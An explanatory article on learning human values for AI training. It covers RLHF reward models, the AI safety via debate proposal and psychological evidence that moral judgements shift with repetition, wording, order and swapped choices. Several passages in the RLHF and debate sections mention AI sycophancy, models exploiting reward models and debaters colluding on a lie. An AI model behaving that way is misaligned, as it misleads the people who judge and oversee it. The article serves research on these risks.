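# Asking people about values in discussion and debate with AI: how human judgements shift, and what that means for training

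## Why ask people about values to train an AI, and what is debate?

Preference elicitation is any procedure for finding out what people prefer, such as a survey, a choice between two options, an interview, or a debate they judge. Economists and pollsters use it to learn about people, while AI developers use it to decide what a system should do. The developers ask people which of several outputs or actions is better, fit a statistical model to the answers, and train the system to produce whatever that model scores highly.

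Researchers ask people about their values because nobody knows how to write those values down as rules. Amanda Askell, a philosopher then working at OpenAI, illustrated the difficulty in a 2018 talk with the principle that one should not harm someone needlessly. Nearly everyone accepts this principle and knows how to apply it. They know, for example, that it is wrong to knock someone over while shaking their hand, but not to push them to the ground to save them from an oncoming car. To put the principle into code, a programmer would have to define harm and what justifies it for every situation the system might meet. People cannot do that, but they can usually say which of two particular cases is worse.

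Many of the questions that matter here are value-laden, meaning that the answer depends partly on what a person considers good, fair or important. Askell gave the example of whether it is better to give medicine or books to a certain family. Part of the answer is factual, such as whether anyone in the family is ill and whether the medicine would help. The rest depends on how much health should count against learning or pleasure, which no one can settle by looking things up. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) argued that developers cannot cleanly separate the facts from the values when they build a model of people's answers.

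Researchers can ask people directly whether they prefer A or B, or, as Irving and Askell suggested, ask which they prefer in light of some argument S. Suppose A is medicine, B is books, and S is that a clinic down the road gives the same medicine away. Many people who had chosen medicine would now choose books, which is reasonable because they have learned a relevant fact. Now suppose S is an eloquent plea for the place of reading in a good life. Some people will switch here too, but it is much harder to say whether they have noticed something they had missed or were only swayed by good prose.

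Askell had a practical reason for wanting people's arguments as well as their answers. If we know the reasons behind people's answers, such as that they put necessary health care above mild entertainment, we can predict their replies to many questions that nobody has asked. She could not rule out that teaching an AI system human values would take tens of millions of short exchanges with people, so learning their reasons might greatly reduce the number needed.

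### Learning a score from comparisons

The best-known method of training on people's preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it at OpenAI to turn GPT-3, a model that merely continued a text, into one that did what users asked. They worked in three steps:

1. A team of 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained the model to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts.
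2. The contractors ranked alternative outputs, for about 33,000 prompts. On these rankings the researchers trained a reward model, which predicts which output a person would prefer and expresses the prediction as a score.
3. The language model answered further prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning adjusted the language model towards answers that scored well.

Developers ask people, called annotators, to compare two answers because this is often much easier than writing an ideal one, and for qualities such as tone or harmlessness there may be no single correct answer to write (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, from Atari games and simulated robots. Comparing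 was also quick, as people took three to five seconds on average to choose, and about an hour of these choices was enough to train a simulated robot to do a backflip.

A formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, links the choices to the score. Each output has a reward r, which nobody observes, and the probability that a person prefers A to B depends on the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

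If A has a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1, the difference is 1, σ(1) is about 0.73, and the model predicts that annotators will choose A 73 times in 100. Equal rewards give 50%. Rewards of 12 and 11 also give 73%, since only the difference matters, so one cannot tell from comparisons alone how good an output is in absolute terms. Christiano and colleagues likened the scale to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings is used to estimate who will win. In training, the developer starts with the annotators' choices and looks for the rewards that make those choices most probable. If 60 annotators in 100 pick A, the best-fitting difference is ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41.

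The formula accounts for chance but not for how the question was worded. Christiano and colleagues allowed for careless annotators by assuming that one answer in ten was random. That kind of noise averages out over many comparisons, but a consistent push in one direction does not. If a phrase in the instructions raises the majority from 60 annotators to 70, the fitted gap roughly doubles, from 0.41 to 0.85, and no one could tell from the data that the phrase caused it.

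Because the score is only a stand-in for what people want, developers use the third step to maximise the expected reward minus a penalty. The penalty is τ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's outputs have drifted from those it gave after step one. Without it, Liu and colleagues warn, a model can exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of improving. Even an accurate score would still reflect the preferences of particular people. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure fitted the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and not to "human values" in any broader sense.

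RLHF is now only one part of this stage of training. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it alongside instruction tuning (the imitation of step one) and a newer kind of reinforcement learning for tasks whose results a developer can verify. Human comparisons matter most where developers can't verify the results, as with value-laden questions.

### The debate game

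A comparison is only useful if the annotator can see which output is better. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) addresses tasks where the annotator can't, because the answer is too technical or its flaw too subtle. Another AI system could point out the flaw, but the annotator might be unable to tell whether the alleged flaw is real. Someone would then have to find any flaw in the criticism, and so on. The paper proposes turning this chain of criticisms into a game.

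Two AI debaters each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which debater gave the most useful true information. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss. The debaters learn by playing against copies of themselves, as Go programs do. After training, the system can give its opening answer without a debate. Because human time is expensive, a reward model trained on human verdicts can judge most of the training debates. Debate resembles RLHF in this respect, and the main difference is what the person reads before choosing.

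Their example is a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, Bob says Bali, and the judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer to that, Bob wins. The debaters don't need to go through beaches, prices and flights. The full case for Bali is an enormous tree of points and counterpoints, and the debate follows only one path down it. That path is evidence about the whole tree because two strong opponents chose it by looking for the weakest spot in each other's case.

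All this depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim holds, the best strategy for both debaters is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They said that experiments are needed to find out whether it holds in a given setting.

They did have a theoretical argument, by analogy with computer science. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below some huge number, which is too many for the judge to count. If her total is false, then her figure for the lower or upper half of the range must also be false, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, Bob again picks out the false part, and they continue until they disagree about only one number, which the judge can test. The judge can therefore reject the false total with some addition and a single check. More generally, if both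 debaters play perfectly, a judge capable only of quick checks can settle any problem in the class PSPACE, roughly everything a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. The same judge checking the work of one adviser can settle only problems in the class NP, which appears to be much smaller.

The mathematics assumes a judge who has limited powers but makes no mistakes, as Irving and colleagues acknowledge. That assumption is much harder to defend for questions about values. The debate about primes ends with a number that anyone can test, but a debate about medicine and books may depend on how much the judge cares about each, and it isn't obvious what would count as a lie about that or who could refute it.

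Many of Irving and colleagues' worries were about the judge. People show belief bias, which means they rate an argument by whether they already accept its conclusion. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, Bob may find no premise that the judge will accept. Ordinary RLHF has a related problem called sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to tell people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Judges may also understand any three consecutive statements in a long debate but fail to follow a hundred. Many sound judgements weigh several lines of evidence together, whereas a debate follows only one. Irving and colleagues also granted that training a very capable system to be as convincing as possible sounds dangerous. They had tried making debate less competitive, but this seemed to make matters worse, because two debaters who are both rewarded for seeming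 honest can agree on the same lie.

They suggested modest remedies. Several judges could vote, better judges could have more weight, training might help, and developers could set aside questions that people judge badly. They also proposed a test that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. The judge gives an opinion after every statement, and if the last statement still changes that opinion substantially, the debate has not converged and the method is not working.

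*AI safety via debate* acknowledges that someone could believe in debate for telling cats from dogs and still doubt it for complex moral questions. Its one formal experiment used a small image classifier as the judge, which had to identify handwritten digits from six visible pixels. The judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% when the pixels were random to 88.9% when two debaters chose them. The paper calls for experiments with biased judges, using subjects on which people answering alone show a known bias, to measure how that bias changes as the debate grows from one step to two and three.

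### The judge as the unknown

The 2019 paper by Irving and Askell gives four reasons why direct answers may be wrong. The first is cognitive or ethical bias, such as favouring one's own group, which affects quick, intuitive answers most. The second is a lack of specialist knowledge: whether an injury amounts to malpractice depends on medicine and law. The third is people's limited capacity to reason through complex problems, since nobody can design a city's best transit system in their head. The fourth is that the correct answer can depend on the community. In a trust game, one player gives money to another, who decides how much to return. Returning at least half may be right in some communities but not others, and a researcher learns the local norm by asking how much the player *should* return, not how much most players do return. OpenAI's summary of the paper, *AI safety needs social scientists*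 (2019), adds that people's judgement of how wrong an action is can vary with whether the question contains the word "morally".

Debaters can plausibly make up for missing knowledge or break a long calculation into pieces. Bias is harder to address, because a debater who can point out a bias can also use it.

Irving and Askell counted an answer as right if it matched what a person would say after learning of their own biases, with all the world's knowledge available and unlimited time to think. They call this reflective equilibrium. In philosophy, the term means the state in which a person's principles and judgements about particular cases fit together, after the person has revised each in light of the other. Irving and Askell's version adds unlimited time and information. They allowed that people might still disagree, and in those cases they wanted an AI system to recognise the disagreement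 and either choose an action that is reasonable on both views or hold back while people deliberate further. They were also unsure whether reflective equilibrium is well defined for real people, whose moral judgements come from a messy mix of processes in which reasoning plays a limited part.

They proposed debate as a way to get closer to that target, but thought it could also make judgements worse. They conjecture that debate acts as an amplifier. If a judge is biased but would rather not be, one debater can point out the bias, the judge corrects for it, and the verdict used in training is better than the judge's unaided answer. But if the judge enjoys hearing the bias confirmed, the debater who panders to it wins, training reinforces the pandering, and the next debates are worse. So there may be a threshold of ability above which debate improves a judge's verdicts and below which it worsens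 them. In her talk, Askell described it as a threshold of "rationality and goodness", which makes it partly a matter of character, and she called the idea speculative. The paper presents the threshold as an intuition, and acknowledges that the region between good and bad judges could be very wide, or that the threshold could vary so much between questions that even strong judges would often fall short.

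We can't tell which side of the threshold a judge falls on without a way to tell better verdicts from worse ones. Irving and Askell recognized that developers want debate for questions that have no other source of truth, where nobody can check whether it worked. They advised starting with questions whose answers the experimenter knows and the judge doesn't, which is easiest for questions of fact. They also suggested a test that comes closer to values, based on an experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers about 5,000 résumés under names that sounded either white or African American. Otherwise identical résumés drew different rates of reply. Nobody knows which applicants deserved a call, but most people would agree that the name should not decide it. An experimenter could add a few steps of debate to the hiring question and see whether the name's effect shrinks or grows.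 This is only a partial test, because it works only for biases that nearly everyone already rejects.

Debate required AI debaters, but the systems of 2019 were far from able to hold a real debate in ordinary language. OpenAI's summary noted that if debate had a flaw that appeared only in discussions of complex, value-laden questions, the available models might be too weak to expose it. Irving and Askell therefore proposed using people as both debaters and judge, so that social scientists could study judges without waiting for the technology. They knew the substitution was imperfect. People can reveal that they are lying through tone and hesitation, and many are unpractised or reluctant liars, so honesty might win among human debaters for reasons that would not apply to machines. In one of their informal trials, on a question in theoretical computer science, the lay judge picked the liar because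 of a misunderstanding of the question that the honest debater never noticed. In the next trial, they let the judge ask questions throughout.

Language models can now argue fluently about almost anything, so researchers can put AI debaters in front of human judges instead of relying on human debaters who are reluctant to lie. Using AI debaters doesn't settle how well people judge, which is the subject of nearly all of the seven questions that Irving and Askell put to social scientists. How good are people as judges with no training? Can researchers tell good judges from bad ones? Does skill at judging carry over from one subject to another? Can training improve that skill? Which kinds of question do people answer more reliably? Would rules for the debaters, such as requiring a calm and factual style, make debates easier to judge? Do groups judge better than individuals?

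For groups, they pointed to Condorcet's jury theorem, which also has a threshold, at 50% accuracy per judge. If eleven judges err independently, their majority is right about 75% of the time when each judge is right 60% of the time, but only about 25% of the time when each is right 40% of the time.

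## Do people have stable answers to questions about values?

Suppose an annotator says that a family should get medicine instead of books. A developer who trains on this answer assumes that the annotator is reporting a view they already had. Psychologists and political scientists know of two other ways people arrive at an answer, and in both cases the annotator might well say "books" next week.

### Settled views, non-attitudes and constructed preferences

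Some answers report a settled view. A person who has opposed the death penalty for twenty years will say so whenever asked. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) lists four signs of such a view: it stays the same over time, it doesn't change when the question is reworded, it predicts the person's behaviour, and it fits with their opinions on related matters.

Other answers don't reflect any view. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that, on several political issues, people's answers to a survey question had little correlation with their answers to the same question at another time. Many might as well have answered at random. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and offering "I don't know" as an option greatly changes the pattern of answers. Ghafouri and colleagues add that knowledgeable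 people give non-attitudes too, since they may also lack an opinion on something they have never considered.

A constructed preference is one that a person forms when asked. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often have no ready-made ranking of the options, so they build one from whichever considerations seem relevant at that moment. He and Sarah Lichtenstein had found in 1971 that people may choose A over B yet give B the higher number when rating each. John Zaller argued in a 1992 book on public opinion that people hold many considerations on both sides of a political issue and answer by sampling the few that happen to be in mind.

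Suppose, following Zaller's account, that the annotator has ten considerations about the gift, seven in favour of medicine and three in favour of books. Each time someone asks, three of the ten come to mind at random and she goes with the majority. She will say "medicine" about 82% of the time and "books" about 18%, although nothing about her has changed. Her preference for medicine is real but weak, and a developer who collected enough of her answers could measure it.

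Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on answers like hers can be defensible. They worry more about two other annotators, one who has no preference and one who thinks of books only because of the question's wording or order. Nobody can tell from a single answer which of the three gave it.

### The same kidney, ten times

One way to separate these accounts is to ask the same people the same question again. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) repeatedly asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney, a value-laden choice that hospitals really face. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website for finding research volunteers, and described each imaginary patient by four or five features, such as the years of life a transplant would add and the number of dependants. Participants completed up to ten sessions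 over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, including six that appeared every time. To make the repeated pairs harder to recognise, the researchers swapped the patients between left and right and shuffled the order of the features.

Three of the six pairs were meant to be easy. In one, both patients had waited five years, but patient A would gain 20 years of life and could work 30 hours a week afterwards, while patient B would gain ten years and could not work. Participants chose A 99.7% of the time. The other three pairs were meant to be divisive. In one of those, patient A would gain ten years, had waited five years and had an elderly dependant, while patient B would gain 20 years and could work twice as many hours, but had waited only three years and had no dependants. Participants chose A 52.9% of the time.

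Boerstler and colleagues measured stability as how often a participant made their own more frequent choice, so someone who picked A eight times out of ten scored 80%. The average was about 99% on the easy pairs. On the three controversial pairs in the larger of their two studies, it was 86–88%, so people departed from their usual choice about 12–14% of the time. Across both studies, they report that people did so on controversial pairs 10–18% of the time.

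Someone who answered by tossing a coin would score about 59% on average over 20 repetitions, not 50%, because chance alone would usually lead them to choose one patient more often than the other. A score of 86% is far above that, so most of these answers can't have been non-attitudes. But individual participants differed widely around this average. On one divisive pair, 20 participants chose the same patient every time, while four split their choices almost evenly. Only five of the 52 participants never changed an answer on any of the six pairs.

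Carelessness doesn't seem to explain why people's answers varied. In the larger study, a window asked people to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. They also spent longer on answers that departed from their usual choice. On the divisive pair described above, those answers took an average of 13.7 seconds, compared with 9.1 for the usual choice. Having too many features to compare doesn't explain it either, since one of the easy pairs differed in all five features and answers to it were still 99% stable.

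The best predictor of a changed answer was how evenly matched the two patients were for that participant. Boerstler and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry formula, which developers also use to train reward models, to estimate how much weight each participant gave to each feature, then added up a score for each patient. On the divisive pairs, the closer the two scores were, the more often the participant changed their answer (a correlation of 0.54 between stability and the gap in scores). This fits a weak preference formed on the spot, but it also fits indifference, as the paper acknowledges. Someone who thinks two patients have equal claims can choose A on Monday and B on Tuesday without any change in their views.

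Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all of a participant's answers from each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the larger study, two models of the same person agreed about 80% of the time, while models of two different people agreed 73% of the time. This comparison understates how much more people agree with themselves than with others, because the models of different people drew on all of their sessions, whereas each model of the same person drew on only 60 answers, which is too few to establish anyone's views. When the researchers simulated a participant who always followed one fixed rule, models from different sessions still agreed only 89% of the time. Inconsistency therefore needs to explain only about nine of the twenty percentage points by which real people fell short of full agreement.

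The researchers analysed only 19 people in one study and 52 in the other, after excluding those who had answered fewer than half of the questions. Most lived in the United States, and none had anything at stake.

An earlier study, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2023), found similar instability in answers to sacrificial dilemmas, such as whether to kill one person to save several others. Boerstler and colleagues report that 8–20% of its participants later changed their answer between "should" and "should not". These figures count changes between two answers, while the kidney figures count departures from a person's usual answer. If everyone departed from their usual answer 14% of the time, any two of their answers to the same question would differ about 24% of the time. By this estimate, the divisive kidney choices were no more stable than the dilemmas.

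### Change of mind or noise?

A developer would want to follow a real change of view and ignore a random one. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, tried to tell the two apart with a larger version of the kidney study. More than 1,400 people took part, and the analysis covered the 404 who had completed at least three of the five sessions and passed the attention checks. Each patient now had eight features, and the six repeated pairs ranged from easy (seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other) to evenly balanced (four against four). On average, people changed their answers between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They again changed their answers more often on the pairs that were close calls for them.

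Keswani and colleagues then fitted a model to each person's answers in each session. If views drift, models from sessions further apart should agree less. Agreement did fall as the time between sessions grew, but only slightly (a correlation of −0.12).

The researchers suspected that different people were changing in different ways. They therefore divided participants at the median on two measures, how often their answers to repeated pairs changed and how much their models changed. This makes half of the participants "unstable" on each measure by definition, so the sizes of the groups can't show how common instability is. The behaviour within each group is more informative:

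- People whose answers were stable came to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on, and gave more weight to the one that mattered most to them. This was true of the 147 whose models were also stable and of the 49 whose models were not.
- Another 55 people changed their answers often while their models stayed much the same. They took many features into account every time, and seem to have kept one way of deciding that left many close calls.
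- The remaining 153 changed in both respects. The importance they gave to each feature moved considerably from session to session, and they answered more quickly than the 55.

Each pattern has at least two explanations. People who use fewer features over time may be tired and cutting corners, in which case a developer should prefer their early answers, or they may be working out what they care about, in which case the later answers are better. People who change in every respect may not have formed a view yet, or may be treating each pair of patients as a fresh problem because the stakes are so high. Keswani and colleagues concluded that researchers can't tell why a person changed from records of their choices alone, even over several sessions, and also need to collect people's reasons.

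One of their results suggests that the changes weren't all noise of a constant size. They trained models to predict each person's choices, and the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people who changed in both respects than for those who were stable in both. For those 153, the error rate also rose with the number of questions since training, clearly so in three of the four tests. Noise of a constant size around a fixed view would have left the error rate flat, so either these people's views were changing or their answers were becoming more random.

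### Inconsistent ratings in training data

The kidney studies were experiments designed to detect instability, whereas Ghafouri and colleagues looked for it in existing data. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' answers on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful requests to an AI were, also out of 100. Developers rarely ask anyone the same thing twice, but both datasets contain similar items scored by the same person. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items in a $5,000 annotation job would cost only another $250.

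Software that compares the meaning of two texts found pairs of similar prompts that the same person had scored. A pair counted as inconsistent if the two scores differed by 15 points or more. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, and in PluriHarms, 240 of 673 (36%) were.

The PRISM figure depends heavily on which pairs are counted. A check in the paper's appendix, using a pool of 43,933 pairs, gives 55%. The paired items were also not always identical. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, only 65 had both identical prompts and identical answers, and only 44 of those had answers from the same AI model. In the other pairs, the annotator may have noticed a real difference.

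Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 exact repeats into four types. They define a measurement artefact as a score that comes from confusion or inattention.

| Type of response | Cases | What the annotator was scoring | Scores from one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
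| Measurement artefact | 4 | A reply that merely repeated the user's words | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing that no one who leads an insurrection is a good person | 63, 85 |

The large number of non-attitudes is little evidence about values, because all 25 concerned pleasantries or factual questions, such as whether one may bury a geocache. Only four of the 44 cases were value-laden, and the researchers classed three of these as constructed preferences and one as genuine. The sorting was also partly circular, because they called a response a non-attitude when they couldn't think of any preference someone might have about the item, so greetings were almost certain to be classed that way. They also examined only inconsistent scores, so the table can't show how common each type is among annotations in general.

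The PluriHarms data can be used to look for framing effects, where rewording a question changes people's answers even though the options stay the same. The textbook example is describing a treatment by its survival rate or by its death rate. The data had only seven pairs of similar requests, and three of these were judged to be the same request in different words. The three pairs asked about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, how to take apart an app to find its security flaws, and how to push a nuclear reactor past its safety systems. In these pairs, 17% of the paired scores differed by more than 30 points. One person scored one version of the reactor request 100 and the other 0.

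The security and reactor pairs had almost the same rate of large individual swings, 22% and 24%. The group averages for the two security wordings were 48 and 49, because people who moved up cancelled out people who moved down, but those for the reactor wordings were 80 and 65, a shift that would not average out over more annotators. It is debatable whether the reactor wordings are equivalent, since one refers to ignoring alarms and the other to maximising power, and a reader could reasonably find the first more sinister. One researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and Ghafouri and colleagues say others should check those decisions.

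In the other four pairs, one request was supposed to be clearly worse. About 8% of the paired scores ranked the two requests in the wrong order by more than 15 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for a description of children tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic version.

The paper claims that for 18.6% of prompts, removing inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on whether the request is harmful. For this analysis the researchers measured inconsistency differently. They grouped the prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and compared how much each person's scores varied within a theme with how much a random selection of that person's scores varied. They then drew groups of five annotators and took a majority vote on each prompt.

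No one answers the same question twice in this analysis. An annotator who considers some privacy requests trivial and others appalling will give widely varying scores within the theme, and so may count as inconsistent merely for telling them apart. According to the appendix, 17 verdicts differed from the full pool's when only the more consistent half of the annotators voted, and 11 differed when only the less consistent half did. Some changes are to be expected when only five people vote, and a comparison with random halves would show how many.

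The more consistent half also gave harm scores that were 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency is a bias towards leniency rather than random noise around a common average. That may be right, but the stricter half wasn't necessarily closer to the truth. The 13 points is the difference between the two halves, although the paper's abstract describes it as the effect of the filter. If the halves are equal in size, dropping one would move the overall average by about half as much.

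The researchers didn't train a reward model, so they couldn't test whether filtering would improve one. They found that age, education, politics and personality explained almost none of the differences in consistency between annotators, so a developer couldn't fix the inconsistency by recruiting a different sort of person.

### Defending a choice one never made

People often don't object when someone attributes to them the opposite of their view, though we might expect them to if their views were settled. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to choose between two faces, secretly swapped the faces, and asked them to explain their choice. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. In the other cases, they confidently explained why they preferred a face they had rejected. Psychologists call this choice blindness. When Hall and colleagues secretly reversed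 answers in a 2012 survey of moral attitudes, participants noticed more of the changes, but still only between a third and a half, and some argued for the opposite of what they had said.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) repeated the experiment with the kind of task that annotators do for RLHF. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. After half of the choices, they saw a new page with the answer they had supposedly selected and had to explain why it was better. For each person, four of these pages showed the answer they had rejected. Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went unnoticed, and 39 of the 50 people missed all four. One of them had chosen a sensible explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown a muddled answer that described Lucifer as a planet, the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

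People's explanations complicate this result. In 42 of the 200 cases (21%), the explanation matched the swapped answer, as in the Lucifer example. But in 69 cases (34.5%), it matched the person's original answer, even though they had not objected. Another 71 explanations were too vague to match either. Nine participants who never objected during the task described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards. Some people evidently remembered more than they reported, and may have assumed the mistake was their own or not worth mentioning.

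People can miss a swap even when they made the first choice carefully and for good reasons, because they may only vaguely remember which unfamiliar text was which once both have left the screen. A researcher would need to show the same pair again on another day to test whether the first choice was arbitrary, and Wu lists this as future work. Many of the choices may have been close calls, since participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, and guessing would have given 50%. The pairs also came from a general collection of helpful and harmless answers, so the result is only indirect evidence about questions of values.

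Choice blindness does not by itself put wrong labels into the training data, because nobody swaps the answers in ordinary annotation. It is more of a problem for the plan to learn from people's reasons. Askell wanted to use people's reasons to predict further answers, and Keswani and colleagues want to use them to distinguish a change of mind from noise. If people can fluently justify a choice they never made, the reasons they give after a real choice may not be the ones that led to it.

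### Where the instability lies

The evidence so far suggests that people have stable answers when one option is clearly better by their own standards, and moderately stable ones when the options are close. In the kidney studies, participants gave the same answer again about 99% of the time on the easiest choices and 80–90% of the time on most of the hard ones. Their answers to the hard choices look more like Zaller's sampling than Converse's random answers. The invented annotator with ten considerations, who changes her answer 18% of the time, would not have stood out among them. The PRISM and PluriHarms ratings are harder to compare with these figures, because a score can move by 15 points without changing which of two answers a person would choose.

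All of this evidence covers short periods. The kidney studies lasted about two weeks, which is too short to show how views change over years. Even a perfectly stable answer may not mean what the developer thinks it does. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of annotators who rate how "helpful" an answer is. One takes the word to mean informative, and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. If each applies their own reading consistently, repeating the question won't reveal the difference.

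Boerstler and colleagues point out a further difficulty for training. To learn how someone trades years of life against years of waiting, a developer needs their answers to cases where the two nearly balance, and those are the answers most likely to change. Debate will presumably have the same problem, since developers want to use it for questions that people can't answer quickly. Researchers who study persuasion also need a comparison group that answers twice without hearing an argument. Otherwise, if 15% of judges change their answer after hearing one, the researchers can't tell whether at least as many would have changed anyway.

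## How much do wording, order and answer format change the answer?

In the kidney studies, some people's answers changed even though the question stayed the same. Psychologists can also change answers on purpose by rewording the question, asking something else first, or changing how people reply. These deliberate changes are a more serious problem for training because they don't average out over many answers.

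### The disease problem

Tversky and Kahneman gave the best-known demonstration in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked students at two North American universities to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes for fighting it. One group of 152 chose between programmes A and B, and another group of 155 chose between C and D.

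| Programme | What the students read | Survivors out of 600 | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 people will be saved | 200 for certain | 72% |
| B | 1/3 chance that 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is | 600 with probability 1/3, otherwise none | 28% |
| C | 400 people will die | 200 for certain | 22% |
| D | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that 600 die | 600 with probability 1/3, otherwise none | 78% |

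C is the same programme as A, because if 400 of the 600 people die, 200 live. D is likewise the same as B. Someone who cares only about how many people live, and with what probability, should choose either the certain outcome both times or the gamble both times. But support for the certain outcome fell by 50 percentage points when the description changed from lives saved to lives lost. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

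They explained it with prospect theory, which says that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each additional life gained or lost counts for a little less than the one before. The word "saved" sets the reference point at 600 dead, so every survivor is a gain, while "die" sets it at 600 alive, so every death is a loss. As a rough illustration, suppose the value of saving some number of lives is the square root of that number, the value of losing them is minus the square root, and we ignore the theory's adjustment to probabilities. Saving 200 is then worth 14.1, which is better than a one-third chance of saving 600, worth a third of 24.5, or 8.2. But losing 400 is worth −20, which is worse than a two-thirds chance of losing 600, worth −16.3, so people prefer the gamble.

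Using the Bradley-Terry formula, a developer would score the certain programme 0.94 above the gamble based on the first group's answers, but 1.27 below it based on the second group's.

Tversky and Kahneman also changed people's answers by describing the same odds in two stages, without switching between saving and dying. Most people disliked a certain loss of 75 lives more than an 80% chance of losing 100. Yet most preferred a 10% chance of losing 75 to an 8% chance of losing 100. Tversky and Kahneman then presented this second choice as a 10% chance that a particular virus carried the disease. If it did, one programme would mean a certain loss of 75 lives and the other an 80% chance of losing 100. The overall odds were unchanged, since 80% of 10% is 8%, but most people now preferred the programme that risked 100 lives, as they had in the first choice.

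### How large is the effect in moral judgement?

The disease problem became famous partly because its effect is so big, so it is a poor guide to the typical framing effect. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) pooled 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. In each experiment, researchers described a moral scenario by either its good outcomes or its bad ones. The scenarios involved harm, fairness, honesty, loyalty and similar concerns. The paper included only experiments in which both versions had the same expected value, and it excluded choices about the participant's own medical care.

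McDonald and colleagues measured the effect with Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of answers within the groups. In experiments where each group saw only one wording, d was 0.50. Journals are more likely to publish experiments that find an effect, and when they corrected for this, d fell to 0.22.

Suppose opinion on a question would be evenly split if the wording had no influence. On a standard conversion, a d of 0.50 means that about 61% choose an option under one wording and 39% under the other. A d of 0.22 means 55% and 45%. The original disease problem has a d of about 1.2, more than five times the corrected average.

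A ten-point gap matters little for predicting one person's answer, but it is enough to change which option the majority picks when opinion is closely divided, as it often is in the cases developers learn most from.

The gap doesn't measure how many people the wording influenced. The same gap could appear if one person in ten followed the wording and nine ignored it, or if many more changed their answers but in opposite directions, so that the changes mostly cancelled out. McDonald and colleagues criticise an earlier meta-analysis, by Demaree-Cotton (2016), for overlooking this when it concluded that about 80% of the moral intuitions in such experiments don't change with the frame. To count the people who change their answers, researchers have to show both wordings to the same people, and only 19 of the 109 articles in the newer meta-analysis had done so.

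Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, one of its authors, has used framing effects to argue that people's moral intuitions are too unreliable to trust without support. If someone approves of an act under one description and condemns it under an equivalent one, at least one of the two judgements must be wrong, even if nobody can say which. Researchers studying judges can use this reasoning to detect error without knowing the right answer, as in Irving and Askell's test with names on résumés. It doesn't establish how much error is too much. McDonald and colleagues say that this depends on what is at stake, which no experiment can settle.

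Not everything sways moral judgements, however. Psychologists used to group framing with priming, in which a cue that people barely notice is supposed to alter what they think. According to The Experimental Philosophy Blog, priming research has since failed spectacularly to replicate, while framing research still looks solid. McDonald and colleagues cite a 2015 meta-analysis by Landy and Goodwin, which found that bad smells and other sources of disgust affect moral judgements less than many psychologists had claimed.

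### The order of the cases

Annotators usually work through a long series of items, and an earlier item can affect the answer to a later one. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, tested this with pairs of moral cases that philosophers often discuss together. In the Switch case of the trolley problem, someone diverts a runaway trolley away from five people onto a side track, where it kills one. In the Push case, paired with it, someone saves the five by pushing one person into the trolley's path. Another pair contrasted a drunk driver who harms nobody with one who kills someone, and a third contrasted snatching a life preserver from a drowning person with failing to offer one's own.

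The order of the cases changed people's judgements of Switch more than their judgements of Push, so people who considered Push first were more likely to rate the two acts as morally equivalent. A likely reason is that people want to be consistent. Someone who has just condemned pushing one person to their death may find it awkward to approve of killing one person with a switch, whereas someone who approves of the switch first can still object to the push.

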